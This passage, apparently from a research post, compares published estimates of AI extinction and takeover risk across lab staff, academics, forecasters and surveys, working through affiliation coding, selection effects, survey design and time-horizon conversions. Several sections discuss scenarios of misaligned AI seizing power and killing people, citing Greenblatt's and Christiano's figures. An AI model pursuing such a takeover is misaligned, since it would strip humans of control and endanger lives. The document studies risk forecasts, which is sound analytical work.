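Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, is harder to classify by affiliation because he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that day, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" and in a footnote put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year looked "more like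 a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, but the headline links the figure to OpenAI.

| Person and date | Employed by a frontier lab at the time | Ever employed by one | Professor, then or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | Yes, Meta | Yes | Yes |
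| Hinton, September 2026 | No | Yes, Google | Yes |
| Song, July 2026 | Yes, Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Barak, July 2026 | Yes, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano, November 2026 | No, board member | Yes, OpenAI | No |

Three of the five count as lab staff if the term covers only people a lab employs at the time, and all five do if past employment counts. If anyone who has been a professor is coded as an academic, four of the five move from the lab staff group to the academic group.

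The best rule for coding affiliation depends on why lab staff might think differently. If the reason is that they see unreleased models, a director on OpenAI's safety committee probably belongs with them, so Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs it, would count as an insider. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Hinton's access, by contrast, ended in 2023. If the reason is money, the relevant group is people who own shares or depend on a lab for income, which could include people who left years ago.

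Some academics also have financial ties to frontier labs. Gold reports that Virtue AI had done work with Anthropic and OpenAI before Meta hired its staff, so Song was a Berkeley professor whose company had frontier labs as clients months before she worked for one. Other academics receive research grants or free computing time from the labs, and their PhD students take paid internships there. A form that asks only for a person's main employer groups them all with professors who have no such ties.

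Big companies cause the opposite problem, because Google and Meta employ far more people outside their frontier teams than inside them. If a survey records only the company, a Google employee who sells storage counts the same as one who trains Gemini.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose that 40% of lab staff and 20% of academics really are worried, a gap of 20 points. Now suppose that 10% of the people whom an analyst labels "lab" are really academics, and 15% of those labelled "academic" really work at a lab. If the mislabelled people hold the typical views of their true group, the survey will show:

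- Lab: 0.90 × 40% + 0.10 × 20% = 38%
- Academic: 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 40% = 23%

Miscoding affiliation shrinks the true gap between two groups by the sum of their error rates, so error rates that total 25% reduce a 20-point gap to 15 points. Errors of this kind can't create a difference between groups that agree, and they can't reverse one unless the two rates sum to more than 100%. A survey that finds a modest gap despite careless coding has therefore probably understated it.

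Mislabelled people may not be typical, though. Someone with both a university chair and a lab job has usually chosen to work on the newest systems, and may think about them differently from colleagues who have only one of those jobs. When most of the mislabelled people have unusual opinions, as LeCun does, the gap can grow or change direction, and the simple formula no longer applies.

### People choose where they work

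Even if a survey without any of these problems found that 40% of lab staff and 20% of academics were worried, that would not show that working at a lab makes people worry.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 new AI graduates are worried about catastrophic AI risk. Many of them want to work on safety where the most powerful models are, so 40% join a lab, compared with 20% of the other graduates. The labs hire 100 worried graduates and 150 others, so 40% of their recruits are worried. Of the 750 graduates who go elsewhere, 150 are worried, or 20%. This 20-point gap arises without anyone changing their mind.

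The same process can make lab staff look less worried. Graduates who think AI is dangerous may refuse to build it, and employees who become frightened may leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Suppose a lab and a university department each have 100 people, 30 of them worried, and 15 of the lab's worried staff move to the department. The worried share drops to 18% at the lab (15 of 85) and rises to 39% in the department (45 of 115).

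Working at a lab could itself change how staff estimate risk, for example if they grow used to risks that their salaries depend on accepting. A single survey shows only the combined result of who joined, who changed their mind and who left.

### A survey that could settle the comparison

A good design would start with staff lists instead of authors, contacts or guests. Each frontier lab would count its employees by broad type of work, such as research, engineering, safety and other work, and an outside organisation would run the survey. Universities would supply lists of their AI faculty, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students, whether or not they had published recently, and safety nonprofits would supply lists of their staff. A roster of superforecasters already exists.

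Within each group the organisers would invite a random sample and follow up persistently with those who didn't reply. AI Impacts spent roughly $100,000 sending $50 rewards to about 2,000 people. The same money would pay 400 people $250 each. A few hundred answers from a sample in which most people reply are more useful than thousands from one in which most don't. If 80 of 100 people invited replied, the true median would have to lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of their answers, whatever the other 20 thought, but if only 15 replied, it could lie anywhere.

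To keep the answers anonymous, the outside organisation would give each lab a shuffled batch of single-use codes, and the lab would hand them out without recording who received which. The organisation would see which lab's batch a code came from but not the respondent's name, so respondents wouldn't have to state their employer. The lab would see neither the returned codes nor the answers.

Everyone would answer the same questions, including Grace and colleagues' one about long-run outcomes, in the same order and the same week.

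The questions about affiliation need as much care as those about risk. Respondents would list their current and recent posts, board seats and research funding from labs, and say whether they own shares in a lab or have used unreleased models. The organisers would choose their main coding rule before seeing any answers, and publish the results under the other rules as well. If the gap between lab staff and academics appeared under only some of the rules, readers would know that it depended on how people like Song and Barak were classified.

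If 40% of one group and 20% of the other were worried, the organisers would need about 80 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 30% and 20%, they would need about 290 from each. Next to every percentage, they would publish the number of people invited, the number who replied and the full spread of answers. This could weaken anonymity, because colleagues could guess who gave an answer in a group of six. A minimum of 20 people per published group would help, and would also allow a median that doesn't depend on the most extreme answers, but smaller labs would have to be merged.

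Finally, the organisers would invite new recruits to take the survey in their first week and again two years later, even if they had left the lab by then. They would ask the same questions of people who had turned down an offer from the same lab. If the recruits' estimates rose by ten points and the other group's rose by two, that would be fairly good evidence that something about the job had changed the recruits' minds.

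If a lab refused to take part, the organisers could sample its staff from public profiles, but the response rate would probably be as low as LEAP's. The labs most likely to refuse may also be those whose staff would give the most awkward answers. The published results should name any lab that declined and leave its row in the table blank.

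## Putting estimates with different wording and time horizons on one scale

Nobody has yet asked lab staff, academics and forecasters the same question in the same week, so anyone who compares them has to use figures like these:

| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Date of estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | September 2026 | None stated |
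| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | September 2025 | None stated |
| AI Impacts median, 5% | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None in one version, 100 years in another | October 2023 | None |
| Tournament medians, 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | End of 2100 | October 2022 | None |
| Summit median, 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | February 2026 | None |

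Hubinger's estimate has the most clearly defined outcome. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, credited him for writing "kill all humans" when many people who talk about existential risk mean very different things by the term.

Amodei's estimate is the hardest to put on a common scale. According to Windows Central, the interviewer asked him how likely AI was to end in disaster. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that he was more focused on the "75% chance that things go really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so either he counts those outcomes as one of the extremes or he was speaking loosely.

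### From ten years to 2100

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years means a 90% chance of surviving each decade, and there are about 7.4 decades between September 2026 and the end of 2100. The risk by 2100 is then:

1 − 0.9^7.4 = 54%

If all the risk falls in the first decade, the figure for 2100 is still 10%.

Hubinger's reasoning doesn't fit a constant yearly risk. He considers present models low risk but worries about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, which he wrote "is happening faster than we thought", according to the British radio station Gaydio. Someone who thinks the risk is low this year and high in a later year is picturing one dangerous transition, after which the risk mostly goes away if people survive.

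The transition could still come after 2036, so his figure for 2100 should be somewhat above 10%. If the transition is equally dangerous whenever it comes, the figure for 2100 is 10% times the chance that it comes by 2100, divided by the chance that it comes by 2036. The table shows the results for two invented sets of chances.

| When the risk falls | Hubinger's 10% becomes, by 2100 |
|---|---|
| All before September 2036 | 10% |
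| At a transition 80% likely by 2036 and 95% likely by 2100 | 12% |
| At a transition 50% likely by 2036 and 95% likely by 2100 | 19% |
| In the pattern that the LEAP experts gave for rapid AI progress | 40% |
| At a constant yearly rate | 54% |

The fourth row uses estimates of AI catastrophe risk that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2026. The median expert's answers for rapid progress (1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100) imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. These experts expected the danger to last much longer than Hubinger seems to. The 12% and 19% figures fit his reasoning better, but he wrote "more than 10%", so every figure in the table is a minimum.

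The same method works in reverse for the tournament. At a constant rate from October 2022, the AI experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.4% a decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%. But the participants also gave estimates for 2030 and 2050, so the constant rate can be compared with what they believed:

| Extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts' answers | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
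| Constant rate that reaches 3% | 0.32% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters' answers | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Constant rate that reaches 0.38% | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.38% |

The constant rate almost exactly matches the experts' estimate for 2050 but is 16 times too high for 2030. The superforecasters put more than 90% of the risk after 2050.

A straight line between the experts' answers for 2030 and 2050 gives a risk of about 0.3% for the decade Hubinger had in mind, so his estimate is more than 30 times theirs. If he thinks nearly all the risk comes before 2036, his estimate for 2100 may be only three or four times theirs. Both ratios are correct, but quoting only one would mislead readers about how much he and the experts disagree.

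Adding a deadline to the AI Impacts question made little difference. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 14.4% for the version that covered the next 100 years and 16.2% for the one without a deadline, a gap that could be chance, and both medians were 5%. Without a deadline, any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to certainty, so people who answered 5% can't have been assuming one. They presumably pictured a single dangerous period or didn't think about dates at all. Either way, it is reasonable to treat the 5% as a rough estimate for 2100.

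Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 10% median for losing control of AI. If spread evenly over a century, that median would be about 1% a decade, a tenth of Hubinger's figure.

The summit question already ends in 2100. Its respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, so much of the 25% risk they estimated may fall in the next few decades, but they gave no estimate for an earlier deadline.

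### How much of "extinction or disempowerment" is extinction?

Dividing an estimate of extinction by one of extinction or disempowerment gives the share that extinction would have to make up for the two to agree:

| Extinction estimate | Extinction or disempowerment estimate | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% | AI Impacts, 5% | 60% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 0.38% | AI Impacts, 5% | 8% |
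| Tournament's AI experts, 3% | Summit, 25% | 12% |
| Hubinger, 10% | Summit, 25% | 40% |
| Hubinger, 10% | AI Impacts, 5% | 200%, which is impossible |

The ratio of one group's median to another's is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from people with different overall views.

The little evidence about the real share is all opinion. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI seizes effectively all power, everyone dies in about 25% of cases, and that on average about half of the people alive die.

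He thinks the AI's industry would kill people as it expanded, unless the AI had some reason to keep them alive. But keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so even a slight reason might be enough. He puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Smaller chances that the AI wants people dead, or kills them all to take over, bring the total to about 25%. One reader who replied put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the usual result.

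In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one. By his figures, at most half of takeovers would lead to extinction. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared superhuman AI with sets of past events it might resemble. He found that the expected degree of AI control over the world was far greater than the odds of extinction, though he calls the exercise rough.

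If extinction makes up 25% of each estimate, the AI Impacts median becomes about 1.3% for extinction alone and the summit median about 6%. If it makes up 85%, they become about 4% and 21%. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, which lies between the two AI Impacts results, so there is no good reason to think those experts and the typical published researcher disagreed about extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% would match the AI Impacts median only if extinction made up about 8% of it, a third of Greenblatt's guess.

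Converting Hubinger's extinction estimate into a takeover estimate gives a much higher number. If he agreed with Greenblatt that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, his estimate of an AI takeover within ten years would have to be at least 40%. He may well think extinction is more likely than that after a takeover, which would make his takeover estimate lower. But whatever percentage he used, his extinction estimate would still be above the AI Impacts median, which also covers disempowerment, because adding disempowerment to his estimate could only raise it.

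Greenblatt's figure includes deaths up to 300 years after a takeover, so the share by 2100 could be lower. It also covers only takeovers by misaligned AI, whereas "disempowerment" could include people gradually and permanently handing over decisions.

Hadshar gives the same people's estimates for both extinction and catastrophe. The AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their 12% for catastrophe, but their extinction estimate for 2030 is only about 6% of their catastrophe estimate. A single conversion factor would therefore be wrong even within one group.

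### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

A third way to average probabilities is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is 1 to 9. For three people's answers, the average is the cube root of the product of their odds, converted back into a probability. With this method, a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts almost as much as one from 10% to 1%.

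Suppose three people in each of three groups estimate the risk of extinction:

| Group | Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 1%, 2%, 60% | 2% | 21% | 6.3% |
| Academics | 6%, 8%, 9% | 8% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Forecasters | 0.01%, 10%, 12% | 10% | 7.3% | 1.1% |

The forecasters have the highest median estimate and the lab staff the lowest. The means are in the reverse order, and the academics have the highest geometric mean of odds. The one forecaster who answered 0.01% pulls down the forecasters' geometric mean, and a single answer of exactly 0% would make it zero regardless of the other answers.

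The choice between median and mean also affects real comparisons. The summit's median of 25% is five times the AI Impacts median, but its mean of 34% is only 2.4 times the mean of 14.4% that published researchers gave for the next 100 years. The summit's guests were more worried on both measures. The medians make them look far outside the mainstream, but the smaller gap between the means suggests that published researchers include a similarly worried minority, which made up a larger share of the summit's guests.

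Hubinger and Amodei are individuals, so it is fairer to ask where each would fall among the survey's respondents. About one in ten researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 25% or more. If Amodei meant an outcome that bad by "really, really badly", he is about as worried as the most worried tenth of respondents. If he meant something milder, he is closer to the middle.

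### The effect of the date

The tournament's forecasters last updated their estimates on 31 October 2022. Axios notes that AI has since improved enormously in autonomy, hacking and its ability to speed up AI research, with much of the improvement coming in the past year. The difference between the experts' 3% and Hubinger's 10% could therefore reflect four years of AI developments as well as his job.

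Repeated measurements of the same group are the best way to separate the two, and the AI Impacts surveys are the largest example. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents came to expect advanced AI much sooner, but their estimates of extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% for the general version of the question and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% for the control version, and neither median changed. So a year of news that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 doesn't necessarily make researchers more worried, though the two surveys included different individuals.

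Individual estimates seem to have moved in both directions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Christiano's estimate seems to have risen. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and Axios reported that in September 2026 he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it "without more robust alignment". The later statement is conditional, so it doesn't show how far he moved. Because informed people disagree about what the news means, no single correction can bring a 2022 estimate up to date.

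In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. In 2026 the median expert on the newer panel put it at 1%, assuming rapid progress. Little more than half the time was left by then, so the yearly risk is about five times as high. The two groups' estimates for 2100 are nearly the same, at 12% and 10%. The news since 2022 may have led experts to expect a catastrophe sooner without making them think it much more likely overall. The comparison is weak, though, because the panel consists of different people, and they gave only 0.08% for 2030 when assuming slow progress.

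If the institute asks the panel the catastrophe question again next year, it can measure how the same people's estimates have changed. Nobody has published repeated estimates from a group of lab staff.

### Which gaps remain

Superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament answered the same question at the same time, and both groups' estimates are medians, so differences in outcome, deadline, date or type of average do not explain the eightfold gap between them. The gap may still depend on who took part and on the percentage format.

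The gap between the summit's guests and published researchers also remains, but its size is uncertain. Both questions covered extinction and disempowerment over roughly the same period. The summit question included causes other than AI, but those would have to account for 20 of the 25 points to close the gap in the medians. People who mostly work on AI risk are very unlikely to attribute that much to them. The two and a half years between the surveys could explain some of the gap.

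Hubinger's estimate is well above the LEAP experts' even in the comparison most likely to close the gap. The experts answered three months before him, assumed rapid progress, and estimated the probability of a catastrophe, which is more likely than extinction. Their median answers imply a risk of about 2% by September 2036, at most a fifth of his figure. This is strong evidence that he is more worried than the typical panel expert, but he is one person and the experts' answers also vary.

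Differences in wording could fully explain some of the other gaps. The tournament's AI experts and the AI Impacts respondents might agree, and so might Hubinger and the summit's guests if they think extinction makes up about 40% of the combined risk. Amodei's 25% can't be ranked against the other estimates until he says what "badly" includes and what period his estimate covers.
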